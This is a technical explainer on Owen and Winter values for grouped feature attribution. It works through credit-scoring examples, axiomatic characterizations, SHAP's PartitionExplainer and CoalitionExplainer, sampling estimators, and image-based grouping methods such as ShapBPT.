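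Zhou and colleagues weakened the null player axiom because they thought it would deny credit to an image region whose pixels can substitute for one another. They argue that if removing any one pixel changes nothing while its neighbours remain, every pixel in the region gets roughly 0. But a null player has to add nothing to every coalition, including those without its neighbours. P and R can also substitute for each other, and neither is a null player, because each adds 12 points to income when the other is absent. If every pixel in a region were a null player, adding them one by one would never change the output, and the region would deserve no credit.

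### The same rule from other axioms

Of the five axioms, additivity has the least obvious connection to fairness. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya (2005), in *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom*, admire it as mathematics but object that it "does not express any fairness property". As Young did for the Shapley value, they replace additivity and the null player axiom with marginality, which requires that a player's share depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. If the postcode adds the same amounts in two games, it must get the same share in both, even if the games differ in other ways. They keep efficiency and both symmetry axioms.

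Their proof simplifies the game for one player at a time. The postcode's contributions come only from the pieces that contain it, so its share stays the same when $12\,u_{\{I,R\}}$ is deleted, leaving $12\,u_{\{I,P\}} - 12\,u_{\{I,P,R\}}$. In this smaller game the three features together are worth 0, and income and location are symmetric, so each group has a total of 0. R's contributions come only from $-12\,u_{\{I,P,R\}}$, where efficiency and the symmetry axioms give −6 to income and −3 each to the postcode and R. R therefore gets −3 in the smaller game, and the postcode must get 3 to bring the location total to 0. By the same argument R gets 3 in the credit game, and efficiency leaves 6 for income. The general proof is by induction on the number of pieces.

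The null player axiom then follows from the others. A null player's contributions are all 0, just as they would be in a game where every coalition is worth 0. Efficiency and symmetry give every player 0 in that game, so by marginality a null player gets 0 in any game. Additivity also follows, because the Owen value is the only rule that satisfies the axioms and it is additive. An analyst who accepts marginality and the other three axioms therefore doesn't have to defend additivity separately.

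Another axiomatization starts from what players lose when others leave. Roger Myerson proved in 1980 that the Shapley value is the only efficient rule with balanced contributions. This condition requires that, for any two players, the first loses as much when the second leaves as the second loses when the first leaves. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008), in *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure*, report that Amer and Carreras (1995) and Calvo, Lasaga and Winter (1996) extended this approach to the Owen value. For grouped players, the condition applies to any two members of the same group and to any two whole groups.

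Suppose the groups are {I, P} and {R}, where the Owen values are 9, 3 and 0. If the postcode is removed, income and R share the 12 points equally, so income falls from 9 to 6. If income is removed, the remaining features get nothing, so the postcode falls from 3 to 0. Each loses 3 when the other is removed. The two-step Shapley value, which gives 6, 6 and 0 here, fails this test. Income loses nothing when the postcode is removed, but the postcode loses all 6 of its points when income is removed. The equal losses are perhaps the easiest way to justify the split of 9 and 3 to someone who finds it odd.

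Efficiency and the two balance conditions together determine the Owen value. By Myerson's theorem, the condition between groups gives each group its Shapley value in the game between groups. The condition within groups fixes the difference between any two members' shares in terms of smaller games, and the group's total then fixes each share. This characterization does not require additivity, the null player axiom or the symmetry axioms.

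Hart and Kurz did not include symmetry among groups as a separate axiom. According to Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, they relied instead on a carrier axiom, which implies that null players do not affect anyone's share. This requires more than giving null players nothing. In a credit model, an analyst can therefore delete a column the model never uses without changing any other column's attribution. If the model uses only income and postcode, and postcode shares a group with an unused column, deleting that column leaves income and postcode each in a group of one. Nothing then distinguishes them, so each gets 6 points, and each must also have had 6 before the deletion.

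He and colleagues still compare groups explicitly, but they require equal totals only in the extreme case where no member of either group ever adds anything unless every member of the other group is present. In the credit example, income and location do not meet this condition, because income adds 12 points to the postcode even without R. They do meet it in a game where all three features are necessary. A further axiom, invariance across games, extends the result to other unanimity games. For example, if only income and postcode are necessary, income's share must be the same as when all three features are. The theorem therefore needs equal treatment of groups only in games where every member is indispensable, but critics of the Owen value find equal treatment hardest to accept in these games.

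### Should a larger group count for more?

Suppose a model awards 12 points only if the applicant's income is high and she passes 100 separate checks on her bank account. An analyst puts the checks in one group and income in another. The Owen value gives income 6 points and each check 0.06. Without the groups, all 101 inputs are symmetric and each gets about 0.12. Grouping the checks therefore gives income 100 times as much credit as any one check, although the applicant loses the same 12 points whether she fails a single check or has a low income.

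Harsanyi raised this objection in 1977, the year of Owen's paper. When every player is indispensable, players who form a group get less than they would separately, so it is hard to see why they would form one. This is called the Harsanyi paradox, or the joint-bargaining paradox. *The Harsanyi paradox and the “right to talk” in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2012) models bargaining in which players keep their right to make proposals after joining a group. A group of 100 then makes proposals 100 times as often as a single player, and the groups' totals depend on their sizes.

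Two rules account for group size by dividing the total between groups with a weighted Shapley value, which splits each unanimity game in proportion to the groups' weights instead of equally. Each group's weight is its number of members. Both rules then divide a group's total among its members as Owen does, based on what each subset of the group could have obtained if the other members had stayed away. Levy and McLean (1989) give the subset the full group's weight in this calculation, while Vidal-Puga gives it a weight equal to its own size.

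Here are the results for three models worth 12 points each. The groups are {I} and {P, R}, and the shares are listed in the order I, P, R. The middle row is the credit example.

| What the model requires | Shapley | Owen | Levy–McLean, by size | Vidal-Puga |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and P (R unused) | 6, 6, 0 | 6, 6, 0 | 4, 8, 0 | 4, 7, 1 |
| I and either P or R | 8, 2, 2 | 6, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
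| I, P and R | 4, 4, 4 | 6, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |

Size weights do best in the bottom row, where all three features are indispensable and both weighted rules treat them equally however the analyst groups them. The weighted rules do worse in the top row. R plays no part in the model, but placing it in the postcode's group takes 2 points from income. Levy and McLean's rule gives both points to the postcode, while Vidal-Puga's gives one of them to R.

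Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga defend this result for bargaining. Someone who says "I will have to check this with my wife" may get a better deal, because the other side then has to convince two people. They also cite the Basque parliament elected in 2001, where a majority took 38 seats. The party EB-IU was a null player because its 3 seats could not turn any losing combination of parties into a winning one, yet the largest bloc, with 33 seats, brought it into a minority government. A null player can evidently matter in politics for reasons that the voting game leaves out. This defence fails for a model, because a column that the model never uses has no other way to affect the score.

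In the credit example, size weights also bring back the duplicate-column problem that grouping was meant to solve, but in the opposite direction. As the lender adds interchangeable location columns, income's Shapley value rises towards 12, while its Owen value stays at 6. With $k$ such columns, the size-weighted rules give income $12/(k+1)$ points, which falls towards 0 as $k$ grows and is 0.12 with 100 columns.

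The theoretical argument for using size as the weight has the same limitation. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga take it from Kalai and Samet (1987). If each group contributes only when all its members are present, ordinary Shapley values give the same group totals as the size-weighted rules. For the lender, this assumption would make P and R joint requirements, giving location 8 points and income 4. But Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga also mention the opposite assumption, that any one member contributes as much as the whole group. P and R behave this way in the lender's actual model, so the ordinary Shapley values give location 4 points and income 8. A group's size therefore counts in its favor when its members are joint requirements and against it when they are substitutes.

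Vidal-Puga's result on the Harsanyi paradox applies to joint requirements too. He shows that his rule avoids the paradox when the game is convex, meaning that a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition it joins grows. The credit game is not convex, because the postcode adds 12 points to income alone but nothing to income and R together. Redundant features that raise the score will break convexity in the same way in any model, and redundancy is one of the main reasons for grouping features.

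Each of the three grouped rules gives the same shares for joint requirements as for substitutes in the table. The Owen value is 6, 3, 3 in both the middle and bottom rows, and the weighted rules give 4, 4, 4 in both. Income's share stays the same because the grouped rules satisfy a property that Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga call coordination. If a group changes internally without affecting what it contributes as a whole, shares outside that group don't change. The two models differ only in what happens when part of the location group is present, so income must get the same share in each. The Shapley value doesn't have this property, which is why it gives income 8 in one model and 4 in the other.

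Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga also show that the Owen value shares most of its axioms with two size-weighted rules. All three satisfy efficiency, linearity, coordination and an axiom under which removing a group of null players changes nothing for the others. Two more axioms single out one rule: a version of balanced contributions within groups, and an axiom for the game in which every player is indispensable. If players receive equal shares in that game, the result is one of the size-weighted rules, and if groups receive equal totals, it is the Owen value. Vidal-Puga's rule and the Owen value satisfy the same version of balanced contributions, so the choice between them depends only on how that game is divided. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga consider equal totals appropriate when each group negotiates through a representative and the representatives have equal power. They prefer size weights when bargaining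 power grows with numbers, as it may for parties that unite in a parliament but keep separate rights to propose laws.

Inputs don't bargain through representatives, so an analyst has to choose between equal totals and size weights on other grounds. If the members of a group record the same fact, equal totals are the better choice, because duplicates and unused columns then don't affect the other groups. Equal totals are hard to defend for the 100 bank checks, but the analyst can avoid them without size weights by leaving the checks ungrouped. Owen's own rule then gives every input 12/101 of a point, the same as size weights would give. Size weights are more useful when the analyst wants to group the checks for another reason, such as a shorter report, and is confident that each check is a separate requirement.

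## Nested groups and the cost of computing them

A single partition cannot show that some features in a group are more closely related than others. The lender who added the county (C) to the postcode (P) and the neighbourhood's average income (R) awards 12 points for high income plus any one of the three. All three columns record location, but P and R are more closely related because the lender looks R up from P. Putting all three in one group ignores this closer relationship, while grouping only P and R ignores their connection to C.

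The solution is to put groups inside groups. Owen sketched this idea in 1977, as Rashid and colleagues note, and Eyal Winter developed it in 1989. The resulting rule, the Winter value, again averages marginal contributions over orders of arrival. Fulop's master's thesis, *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), defines it using only the orders in which the members of every group, at every level, arrive consecutively. Winter's example was trade, with municipalities grouped into regions, regions into states, states into countries and countries into free-trade areas.

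### A four-input tree by hand

Let the lender's tree have income on one side and location on the other. Location splits into the county and the pair {P, R}, and the pair splits into its two members. Four inputs can arrive in 24 orders. Keeping the three location columns together leaves 12, and keeping P and R together as well leaves 8:

| Order of arrival | I | C | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, C, P, R | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
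| I, C, R, P | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| I, P, R, C | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| I, R, P, C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| C, P, R, I | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, R, P, I | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P, R, C, I | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R, P, C, I | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the same column order, the Shapley values are 9, 1, 1 and 1, and the Owen values with all of location in one group are 6, 2, 2 and 2. Adding the inner group therefore changes only how credit is split within location. Income still gets 6 points, because a group's total under Winter's rule does not depend on how the group is subdivided.

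Nesting keeps redundant columns from reducing the county's Owen value, just as grouping did for income. If the lender looks up one more column from the postcode and adds it to the flat location group, the county's value falls from 2 to 1.5. If the column joins P and R in the inner group instead, the county's value stays at 3 points.

The county gets as much as P and R combined because Winter's axioms extend Owen's symmetry among groups to every level of the tree, for groups directly within the same larger group. The objection to equal totals therefore applies at every level too. If all four features were indispensable, this tree would still give them 6, 3, 1.5 and 1.5. In a tree where every group splits in two, an indispensable feature's share halves with each level down.

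Rashid and colleagues write the rule for such binary trees as a recursion. Let $W_i(Q, T)$ be the share of player $i$ when group $T$ joins a set $Q$ of players who are already present. If $T$ splits into $T_1$ and $T_2$, and $i$ belongs to $T_1$, then

$$W_i(Q, T) = \tfrac12\, W_i(Q, T_1) + \tfrac12\, W_i(Q \cup T_2, T_1).$$

So the half of the group containing $i$ joins once without its sibling and once with it, and the two results count equally. When $T$ contains only $i$, the share is the marginal contribution $v(Q \cup \{i\}) - v(Q)$. The calculation starts from the whole tree with no features present, $W_i(\varnothing, N)$. The postcode is three splits down, so its share is the average of $2^3 = 8$ marginal contributions. The only nonzero one is the 12 points the postcode adds when income is present and both C and R are absent, so its share is $12/8 = 1.5$ points.

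### Counting model evaluations

Grouping reduces the work because the calculation can skip most coalitions. Rashid and colleagues give an example with six players in the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. Under the Shapley value, player 1 can join any subset of the other five players, so there are $2^5 = 32$ marginal contributions to compute. Under the Owen value, player 2 can be present or absent, and each of the other two groups is either entirely present or entirely absent, so there are $2 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 = 8$. The four contributions where the other two groups are both absent or both present have weight 1/6 each, and the other four have weight 1/12 each.

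The saving is smaller for the whole set of attributions, because player 3 has two partners and its attribution requires 16 contributions. Attributions for all six players require the worths of 40 of the 64 coalitions. With one layer of groups, computation still grows exponentially with both the number of groups and the size of the largest one. Nesting can remove this exponential growth if the tree is balanced.

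Take a binary tree over $n = 2^d$ inputs, with $d$ levels of splits. Suppose the worths with and without a group are already known for some set of outsiders. Splitting the group then takes two new evaluations, one for each half alone with those outsiders. At the root there is one group and one set of outsiders, the empty one. Each level down doubles the number of groups, and it also doubles the number of situations in which each group appears, since its sibling may be absent or present. Level $k$ therefore has $2^k \cdot 2^k = 4^k$ splits to make, and the total is

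$$2\,(1 + 4 + \dots + 4^{d-1}) = \tfrac23\,(4^d - 1) = \tfrac23\,(n^2 - 1).$$

The last step uses $4^d = (2^d)^2 = n^2$. Rashid and colleagues derive the same growth rate from a recurrence, although the closed form in their appendix has $d-1$ in place of $d$, which would make the first split free. Adding the two evaluations for the empty and the full coalition gives these totals:

| Inputs | Levels | Balanced binary tree | All coalitions |
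|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| 8 | 3 | 44 | 256 |
| 16 | 4 | 172 | 65,536 |
| 64 | 6 | 2,732 | about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 1,024 | 10 | 699,052 | about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$ |

This works only if the tree is balanced. If each split separates one input from the rest, the tree has about as many levels as inputs, and the total is $2^n$ again. The lender's tree has this shape. Only 8 of its 24 orders count, but those 8 still include all 16 coalitions, so the nesting changes the answer without reducing the number of evaluations.

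Quadratic growth is still too much for images. A 256 by 256 pixel image has 65,536 inputs, and computing their Owen values with a balanced tree of 16 levels would take about 2.9 billion evaluations of the classifier. In practice, image software has to stop splitting groups long before it reaches single pixels.

### How PartitionExplainer works

The SHAP software library computes these values with a routine called PartitionExplainer, which was its default for text and images when Fulop wrote. An analyst can supply the tree or let the library build one by clustering related features. Rashid and colleagues give the procedure in pseudocode:

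1. Evaluate the model with every input masked and with none masked. The difference is the credit for the root, which contains all the inputs.
2. Take a group $T$ and a set $Q$ of outsiders already present, for which $v(Q)$ and $v(Q \cup T)$ are known.
3. Split $T$ into its two halves and evaluate each half alone with the outsiders, $v(Q \cup T_1)$ and $v(Q \cup T_2)$.
4. Add four entries to the queue, each with half the weight of the old one: each half with its sibling absent, and each half with its sibling present.
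5. Repeat until only single inputs remain or the evaluation budget is spent. Each remaining entry then divides its weighted contribution, $v(Q \cup T) - v(Q)$, equally among its members.

Computing $W_i$ separately for each input would evaluate the same coalitions many times. This procedure avoids this repetition by handling all members of a group together until the group splits.

On the lender's tree, the first step gives 0 points with everything masked and 12 with nothing masked. The first split takes two evaluations, income alone and location alone, and both give 0. Income contributes 0 without location and 12 with it, an average of 6. Location also averages 6, by the same calculation. If the budget runs out here, the method divides location's 6 points equally among its three columns, so the analyst sees 6 for income and 2 for each location column. Four more evaluations split location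 both with and without income, which leaves income at 6 and changes the location columns to 3, 1.5 and 1.5.

Dividing an unsplit group's credit equally can give credit to an input that the model ignores. Suppose the model uses only income and the county. The first split gives the same worths as before, so stopping there still gives each of the three location columns 2 points. The full calculation gives the county 6 points and the other two columns none. The finished Winter value satisfies the null player axiom, but a run that stops early may not, and the list of attributions alone doesn't show which groups were still unsplit when the budget ran out.

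Typical evaluation budgets leave pixels in large groups. Rashid and colleagues ran the procedure on images with 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations. On a balanced tree, completing three levels takes 42 evaluations and completing five takes 682, not counting the initial two. Even 1,000 evaluations spread evenly would therefore divide the image into little more than 32 regions, and every pixel in a region would have the same attribution. A tree that separates an object from its background in a few splits makes better use of the same budget.

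The order of splitting matters too, and Rashid and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their main text, the procedure next splits the group with the largest total credit, which concentrates the budget on regions that seem to matter. In their pseudocode, it splits the entry with the largest weight, and because weights halve at each split, it works through the tree level by level. Splitting by credit reaches small important regions sooner, but it can miss a group whose members' effects cancel. If one half of a region raises the score by 5 and the other half lowers it by 5, the region's total is 0 and the procedure is unlikely to split it.

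Fulop documents two further controls. Users can make a group indivisible by giving it a negative distance in the clustering, so its members share the credit equally. Another setting, `fixed_context`, evaluates each half only with its sibling absent or only with it present. This needs fewer evaluations but no longer averages over both situations. For the lender, income contributes 0 points in one situation and 12 in the other, so this setting matters more than anything in the tree.

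### Owen values or Winter values

SHAP's documentation describes PartitionExplainer as a method that "results in the Owen values from game theory". In GitHub pull request 3666, a proposed change to the library's code, Fulop argued that the output is "not as stated the Owen value but the Winter Value" for the clustering. The thesis attributes the confusion to game theorists often describing Winter values as recursive Owen values.

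Fulop is right about the definitions. The Owen value uses a single partition, while PartitionExplainer uses a binary tree that usually has several layers. The two rules agree in small cases, such as three inputs with one pair grouped, or four inputs split into two pairs. They also agree for linear models, where the output equals the ordinary Shapley values, according to the documentation. If masked inputs take baseline values or independent draws, a feature in a linear model contributes the same amount whenever it is added, so leaving some orders out of the average doesn't change the result.

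The name "Owen values" can mislead once a group has three members, because a binary tree has to pair two of them before adding the third. An analyst who declares location as one group, {C, P, R}, would expect 2 points for each column, but a complete run gives 3 to the column left out of the pair and 1.5 to each of the others. This can happen even if the model treats all three columns alike. A report of such numbers should therefore include the whole tree as well as the top-level groups.

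The documentation is correct that a group of correlated features gets the same total credit it would get as a single feature, however the model behaves when masking separates them. That total depends only on coalitions that contain all of the group or none of it, so unrealistic combinations within the group can affect only each member's share.

### An explainer for user-defined groups

Pull request 3666 also proposed a way to compute Winter values for trees in which a group can have any number of parts. This method became CoalitionExplainer, which SHAP's developers added in version 0.48.0 in June 2025, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). The user writes the groups as a nested dictionary, in which named groups can contain further named groups.

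Fulop's method works differently from PartitionExplainer. For each input, it follows the path from the root of the tree and lists every combination of absent and present siblings at each step. It then evaluates the model once for each distinct coalition and adds up the weighted differences. With $K$ siblings at one level, the computation for that level grows as $2^K$, so a flat list of many features still takes as much computation as the Shapley value. Fulop also reports that the thesis version could not work from the top down, stop early or run in parallel, and that long paths used a lot of memory.

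SHAP's official example, *Simple California Demo 2.0*, applies the explainer to a house-price model with eight features. One of the demo's trees has a group for four house characteristics and a group for the area, which contains a pair for location and a pair for the neighbours. Computing exact Winter values for that tree requires 52 of the 256 coalitions. The other trees include a flat one, which should reproduce the Shapley values, and the binary tree that PartitionExplainer uses.

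In both checks, which used about 100 districts, CoalitionExplainer produced matching values but took longer. It matched the exact Shapley values in 25 seconds, while the library's exact routine took 10. It matched PartitionExplainer's values in 5 seconds, while PartitionExplainer took 2 when it also received its tree in advance. But the example does not test CoalitionExplainer on the non-binary trees Fulop designed it for, because the code calls PartitionExplainer in both runs with non-binary groups. The printed output still labels the results of those runs as Winter values for a non-binary hierarchy.

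The developers have kept the explainer working since then. Version 0.49.0, in October 2025, fixed how it builds trees, so results from the previous version are worth recomputing. Version 0.52.0, in May 2026, removed a warning about outdated use of NumPy, the numerical library SHAP uses. SHAP can therefore compute ordinary Owen values for groups of three or more if the user declares a single layer of groups and the groups are small enough.

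The example also recommends Winter values from a binary tree as a good estimate of Shapley values, and Fulop found the two close for most districts in the same data. The example explains this by saying that the calculation measures each feature's contribution with all the others masked and with none masked, and that these two contributions bound its attribution. The credit model with P and R alone is a counterexample, because the postcode adds nothing in either case, yet its Shapley value is 2. The agreement for house prices may only mean that the features interact weakly in that model, since Winter and Shapley values are equal when there are no interactions.

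### Estimating Owen values by sampling

Some groupings are too large for any exact method. *Approximation of group explainers*, a Discover Financial Services paper on sampling, gives the example of 200 features in 30 groups. The groups alone form $2^{30}$ coalitions, more than a billion, before the calculation divides credit within any group. If the mask uses independent draws, each coalition's worth is also an average over many rows of background data.

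The alternative is to sample. In Owen's formula the weights on a player's marginal contributions add up to 1, so one can treat them as probabilities, and the Owen value is then the expected contribution in a random draw. To estimate it for feature $i$, *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* repeats four steps:

1. Draw a set of other groups. Choosing the size of the set at random, with every size equally likely, and then a random set of that size gives exactly Shapley's weights.
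2. Draw a set of other members from $i$'s own group in the same way.
3. Take one row of background data to fill in all the absent features.
4. Evaluate the model with feature $i$ known and again with it masked, and record the difference.

The estimate is the average of the recorded differences. Drawing just one row with each coalition greatly reduces the computation. The more obvious approach, drawing $K$ coalitions and averaging each one's worth over $K$ rows, requires computation proportional to $K^2$. Using a single row per coalition makes each difference noisier, but this noise also averages out, so the method achieves the same rate of convergence with computation proportional to $K$. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already sampled this way for the Shapley value, without proving how fast the estimate converges.

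The theorem for grouped features covers masking by independent draws. If the model's outputs on the masked cases have finite variance, the typical error after $K$ samples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, and the mean squared error in proportion to $1/K$. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many samples.

In the credit example, with income in one group and P and R in the other, a random draw for the postcode gives 12 points with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The mean is 3, the Owen value, and the standard deviation is about 5.2. The typical error is about 0.5 points after 100 samples and about 0.05 after 10,000. The rate at which the error shrinks does not depend on the number of features, but each feature needs its own samples. With 1,000 samples each, 200 features take 400,000 evaluations, which is practical for a credit model but much less so for a large language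 model.

More sampling cannot make up for too little background data. If the analyst keeps resampling a small dataset, the estimate converges to the Owen value for those rows. The gap between that value and the value for the whole population shrinks only as the dataset grows, at the same square-root rate.

Because each feature has its own samples, the estimates may not add up exactly to the model's score. Sampling entire admissible orders would fix this. If one row of data fills in the absent features throughout an order, the contributions in that order add up to the difference between the score and the model's output on that row. Shuffling the parts of every group at every level extends this approach to the Winter value.

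When sampling on a fixed budget, the spread of the samples gives a margin of error for each attribution, and a second run with new samples shows how much the attributions vary. PartitionExplainer's error comes from stopping partway through the tree, and it repeats exactly with the same tree, mask and budget. If a column the model doesn't use gets 2 points in the first run, it will get 2 points in every run, so rerunning won't reveal the error. Raising the budget until the attributions stop changing is a better check, though it can still miss a group whose parts cancel.

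## How the choice of groups changes the answer

Grouping the lender's three features by subject, as {I} and {P, R}, gave Owen values of 6 for income (I) and 3 each for the postcode (P) and the neighbourhood's average income (R). Grouping them by who supplied them, as {I, P} and {R}, gave 9, 3 and 0. Four orders are admissible under the second partition:

| Order of arrival | I | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|
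| I, P, R | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| P, I, R | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| R, I, P | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| R, P, I | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 9 | 3 | 0 |

R now gets zero, even though the model uses it. R adds 12 points when income is known and the postcode is not, so it is not a null player. But income and the postcode arrive together in every admissible order, so R joins either both of them or neither, and the 12 points are never counted.

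The axioms determine how to divide the credit only once a partition is chosen, so 6, 3, 3 and 9, 3, 0 both satisfy them, each for its own partition. Across all the partitions of these three features, income gets from 6 to 9 points and R from 0 to 3. An Owen value is therefore incomplete without its partition, just as a Shapley value is incomplete without its mask. This matters most when the person choosing the groups has a stake in the result, as in an audit. The choice of groups must be justified from outside the theory, and researchers have tried to do this using expert knowledge, statistical dependence between inputs, the regions of an image and interactions inside the model.

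### Expert knowledge

Credit scoring makes a good case for expert groups, because lenders can record the same facts in several ways. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, describe a lender that counts late payments of under three months in one column, $x_1$, and those of over three months in another, $x_2$. The lender could equally well record the total, $\tilde x_1 = x_1 + x_2$, next to the number over three months, $\tilde x_2 = x_2$. With income as $x_3$, these two models give every applicant the same score:

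$$f = \sigma(-10 + x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3), \qquad g = \sigma(-10 + \tilde x_1 + \tilde x_2 + x_3).$$

Here $\sigma(z) = e^z/(1+e^z)$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose an applicant has no late payments under three months, 40 over three months and an income of 20, and masked values are replaced with zeros. In the first format, either $x_2$ or income is enough to raise the output from about 0 to about 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2 and $x_1$ gets 0. In the second format, any one of the three columns is enough, so each gets 1/3. The late payments therefore get a total of 1/2 in the first format and 2/3 in the second.

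If the two late-payment columns form a group, the group gets 1/2 in both formats. The game between groups uses only the worths of coalitions in which each group is entirely known or entirely masked, and these worths stay the same under any reversible recoding of the group's columns. The split inside the group still depends on the format. The columns' Owen values are 0 and 1/2 in the first format, and 1/4 each in the second.

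Chen, Chen and Ye also show that adding up Shapley values can reward a worse record. In the model $\sigma(-10 + 10x_1 + 10x_2 - 10x_3)$, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ describe late payments, and let all three features equal 2. The Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ then add up to 1.33. Raising $x_1$ to 4 lowers their sum to 1.17, because the output stays near 1 while the negative credit of $x_3$ shrinks. Treated as a group, $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 1 in both cases. The same thing happened in a model of a public credit dataset with ten features, for a single applicant chosen to illustrate the point. When one of the applicant's late payments moved from the 30–59 day column to the 60–89 day column, the summed Shapley values for late payments fell, but the Owen total did not.

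They advise grouping features when they describe one characteristic in the same unit, when one is a ratio calculated from another, or when they should all push the group's credit the same way. This assumes that the expert's categories suit the model. An expert might well group the 100 bank checks from the earlier example, since they all describe one account, but equal totals are hard to defend there. Experts can also have good reasons for more than one partition. A data quality team would probably prefer to group features by supplier, and it would report 0 for R.

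### Statistical dependence and stability

Groups can also come from the data instead of an expert. Miroshnikov and colleagues cluster features with the maximal information coefficient, which measures how much information one variable gives about another. Unlike ordinary correlation, it detects relationships that don't follow a straight line. The clustering produces a tree, and cutting it at a chosen strength of dependence divides the features into groups.

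Their main argument for such groups is stability. Many models can fit the same data about equally well, so a lender who retrains a model may get one that makes nearly the same predictions in a different way. They call attributions stable if models with similar outputs on realistic cases also have similar attributions.

Independent draws can fail this test badly. Suppose a dataset contains income twice, as $x_1$ and $x_2$. For each applicant, the models $x_1$ and $101x_1 - 100x_2$ then give the same score. Under independent draws, an applicant whose income is one unit above average gets attributions equal to the coefficients, which are 1 and 0 in the first model and 101 and −100 in the second. Increasing 100 and 101 by the same amount widens the gap, without limit. Conditional draws avoid the problem because they only use combinations that occur in the data, but they are hard to compute.

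The two income columns together get 1 in both models. More generally, if groups are statistically independent, their totals are the same with independent draws as with conditional draws, and therefore equally stable. Miroshnikov and colleagues add that the totals from the two kinds of draw are approximately equal if the groups are only weakly dependent.

The individual attributions in a group can be unstable even when their total is stable. The Owen values in the second model are still 101 and −100, because every partition gives the same attributions in a linear model under independent draws. Grouping therefore helps a lender who tells applicants that income counted in their favour, but not one who reports each column separately.

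The result also depends on where the analyst cuts the tree. In the credit example, R follows from P, so these two merge first. A strict cut keeps all three features apart and gives income 8 points. A looser cut merges P and R and gives income 6. A cut loose enough to put all three in one group gives income 8 again. Miroshnikov and colleagues also develop rules that use the entire tree, so no cut is needed. The Winter value also uses the entire tree, and here it gives income 6 points and P and R 3 each.

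Dependence is a property of the population, though, and the model may use two dependent features for different purposes. Dependence also varies by place. In a city where rich and poor live far apart, income and location might be dependent enough to fall into one group, while the same cutoff would separate them in another city. The same applicant, scored by the same model, would then get 8 points for income with one city's data and 6 with the other's.

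### Trees built from an image

No expert can list the groups for thousands of pixels, so image software needs an automatic rule. SHAP's default is to cut the image into rectangles, halving each one along its longer side. Rashid and colleagues build the tree from the picture instead. Their method, ShapBPT, starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest value of

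$$\text{dist} = C^2 \cdot A \cdot \sqrt{L},$$

where $A$ and $L$ are the area and perimeter of the merged region, and $C^2$ adds up the squared range of each colour channel within it. The area term keeps the tree reasonably balanced. The method assumes that neighbouring pixels of similar colour deserve similar attributions.

Rashid and colleagues compared this tree with SHAP's rectangles in seven experiments. Three explained a ResNet50 and two vision transformers, using 574 to 621 photographs each from ImageNet-S50, which includes outlines of the objects. Others covered object detection, facial attributes and defects in hazelnuts, and one used an artificial model. The other methods tested included LIME, which was limited to 1,000 evaluations like the two trees, and GradCAM, a popular gradient-based method. Two measures tracked how the model's output changed as the pixels with the highest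 attributions were added or removed, and two assessed overlap with the object's outline.

Averaged over the experiments, ShapBPT did better than the rectangular groups and most other methods. But on the ResNet50, the rectangular groups did slightly better when pixels were revealed in order of attribution, and GradCAM came close to ShapBPT on overlap. On SwinViT, one of the vision transformers, ShapBPT had the best results on every measure.

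The artificial model's output is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible, so a pixel contributes the same amount whenever it is added. Every tree therefore gives the same attributions once the calculation is complete. ShapBPT still did better than the rectangles with the same number of evaluations, and the rectangles needed far more to catch up. That advantage must come entirely from reaching the object's outline in fewer splits. This is useful when few evaluations are possible, but it doesn't show that ShapBPT's groups would give better attributions than rectangles if both calculations were completed. For the real models, the experiments don't separate the benefit of reaching the outline sooner from any difference in the completed attributions.

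Colour is the most important factor in building the tree. In a test on 100 images with 100 evaluations each, removing the colour term lowered the best overlap by 24.4%, while removing the perimeter term lowered it by 3.8%.

Rashid and colleagues also ran a user study. Twenty graduate students with a background in machine learning compared explanations for four photographs, of a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign and a bench. For each photograph, the students ranked four unlabelled heatmaps by how much each one helped them understand the model's prediction.

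| Method | Ranked first | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| GradCAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP's rectangles | 6% | 3.24 |

The preference for ShapBPT over the rectangles was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00008), but its lead over GradCAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) was not significant at the usual 5% level. The students said they liked ShapBPT's clear, crisp maps. They had no way to check which pixels the model had used, so the study is better evidence of how well the maps are presented than of how accurate they are. Rashid and colleagues call the study small and preliminary.

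A tree based on colour will mislead when colour boundaries differ from the ones that matter to the model, as with a moth on bark of the same shade. More evaluations can split a bad region further, but each pixel's attribution still depends on the larger regions above it. A segmentation model such as Segment Anything, which outlines whole objects, might do better, but its outlines overlap and don't nest, so someone would first have to turn them into a tree.

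### O-Shap and the T-property

Zhou and colleagues, in their February 2026 paper on O-Shap, argue that a tree for images should also meet a condition they call the positive T-property. A segment is positive for a category if the model's score for that category reaches a threshold when all other pixels are masked. Under the positive T-property, if a segment is positive for a category, every larger segment in the tree that contains it must be positive for that category too. For example, if the model recognises a dog from its face alone, it must still recognise a dog in every larger segment that contains the face.

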